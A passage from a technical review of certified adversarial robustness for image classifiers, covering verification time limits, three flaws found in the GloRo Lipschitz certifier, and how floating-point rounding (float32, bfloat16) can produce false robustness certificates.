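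Shortening an already long time limit matters much less. When Kaulen and colleagues reduced it from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell slightly, but the networks on the fronts stayed mostly the same. At 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208 for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 for SABR. The paper describes this as a more than tenfold reduction, but these figures show a six- to sevenfold reduction.

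A time limit on verification has no direct effect on clean accuracy. It can still increase the measured loss of clean accuracy, because researchers who want high certified accuracy from a limited verifier have to give interval bounds more weight during training. Kaulen and colleagues nevertheless recommend designing networks that take little compute to verify. At 2/255, this would probably widen the clean-accuracy gap, since the networks that are easiest to verify are also the least accurate.

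### Errors in a certifier

An error in the certifier can make certified accuracy too high, unlike a time limit, which can only make it too low. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws in the program that Leino and colleagues wrote for GloRo, which certifies images using an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved its code correct in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking.

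The most damaging flaw was in how the program calculated the Lipschitz bound. The program uses power iteration to estimate how much each layer's matrix M can stretch an input. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by M and its transpose, which gradually turns the vector towards the direction that M stretches most. After each step, it divides the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹, which is added to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights are very small, the length can be smaller than 10⁻⁹, and the program then underestimates the stretch. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the estimate was about 6% too low.

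Tobler and colleagues exploited this flaw with an ordinary MNIST network with no special robustness. They repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. These changes cancel out, so the network's answers and its correct Lipschitz bound stayed practically the same, but the program's estimate of that bound became far too small. The program reported 98.42% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set, so the network's true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

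Another flaw was that the program left out every class whose score tied with the top class's, when it should have compared the top class with all the others. If all the scores were equal, there were no classes left to compare, and the program certified the image at any radius. The third flaw was a rounding error that produced Lipschitz constants of zero for networks with extremely small weights.

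More generally, power iteration approaches the true stretch from below, so stopping it early makes the Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large. The verified program uses Gram iteration, which approaches the true stretch from above. It replaces M with MᵀM several times, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and undoes the repeated multiplication by taking further roots. The table shows both methods for a matrix that doubles one input and leaves another unchanged, so the true stretch is 2. Power iteration starts from the vector (1, 1).

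| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

For normally trained networks, the difference is small. Tobler and colleagues trained three networks with GloRo and certified each with both programs. Certified accuracy under the verified program was lower by 0.01 points on MNIST, 0.03 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.22 on CIFAR-10. These were small, fully connected networks, and the CIFAR-10 one had only 57.7% clean accuracy, so the difference could be larger for the best published networks. LiResNet also relies on power iteration, according to Hu and colleagues. The MNIST result of 98.42% came from deliberate tampering, so it does not cast much doubt on GloRo's published 62.8% at the same radius.

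### Rounding errors

Even a correct certifier usually proves robustness for an idealised network that calculates with exact real numbers. In practice, networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether this rounding can invalidate the verified program's certificates.

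In networks running in float32, the common 32-bit format, Murray at first found false certificates only at radii too small to matter, from about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. An attack on every certified test image found none at the standard radii for these networks, which are 0.3 on MNIST, 0.25 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.141 (36/255) on CIFAR-10.

Murray tampered with the MNIST network by adding a million to the output of every neuron in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. With exact arithmetic the two changes almost completely cancel. In float32, adding such large numbers causes rounding errors that the subtraction does not remove. The network still had 98.33% clean accuracy, and the program certified 9,549 test images, but attacks succeeded on 24 of them, so those certificates were false. The same change produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on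 CIFAR-10.

To rule out such cases, Murray calculates how far rounding could move the class scores for any image within the radius, and requires the margin to cover that as well:

margin > L · ε + rounding bound

L is the Lipschitz bound for the margin between the two classes. A second version uses measurements from a 64-bit copy of the network to tighten the rounding bound.

| Dataset | Clean | Certified, exact arithmetic | Certified, float32 | Certified, float32 with measurements |
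|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.40% | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.10% | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.74% | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

On CIFAR-10, the stricter requirement cuts certified accuracy by more than half. Murray found no false certificates at this radius, so the drop does not mean that half of them were false. The rounding bound assumes the worst case, and CIFAR-10 images contain many values while the radius is small, so the possible rounding error is large compared with the perturbation. A network with the same hidden layers lost less than a percentage point on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters.

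The ℓ∞ results also assume exact arithmetic. α,β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound verifier that Kaulen and colleagues used, ignores rounding errors in both the network's calculations and its own. Murray also tried DeepPoly, an ℓ∞ verifier that can account for rounding. On the CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy fell from 41.26% to 3.00% when DeepPoly accounted for float32 rounding.

### LipNeXt and low precision

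Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16 for speed. This 16-bit format rounds by up to 0.4% per operation, compared with 0.000006% for float32. LiResNet was unstable in bfloat16, so they trained it in float32.

The coarse rounding of bfloat16 could leave LipNeXt's matrices not quite orthogonal. The certificates assume a Lipschitz constant of 1, which holds only if no matrix stretches its input. Each of the 32 blocks multiplies by an orthogonal matrix three times, for 96 multiplications in all. If each one could stretch the input by 0.1%, the constant could be as high as 1.001⁹⁶, or about 1.10, and a certificate for a radius of 36/255 would cover only about 33/255. Replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every epoch should keep the error small, but storing the result in bfloat16 would round it again.

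Rounding while the network runs is a separate problem. A typical CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 29, and LipNeXt's layers are designed to preserve length. Rounding every value in such a vector by 0.4% can move it by up to 0.11, close to the 0.14 allowed to an attacker at radius 36/255. Actual rounding errors are usually smaller and rarely move the vector towards another class, so they would probably affect only images with margins close to the threshold. But a proof has to exclude the rare cases too. In Murray's tests with float16, a 16-bit format more precise than bfloat16, the method that accounts for rounding could not certify any images.

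Running the final network in 64-bit arithmetic would avoid most of the difficulty. At that precision, accounting for rounding removed none of the certificates for Murray's networks. But the proofs would then apply only to the 64-bit version of LipNeXt, which would need far more computation than the 16-bit one.
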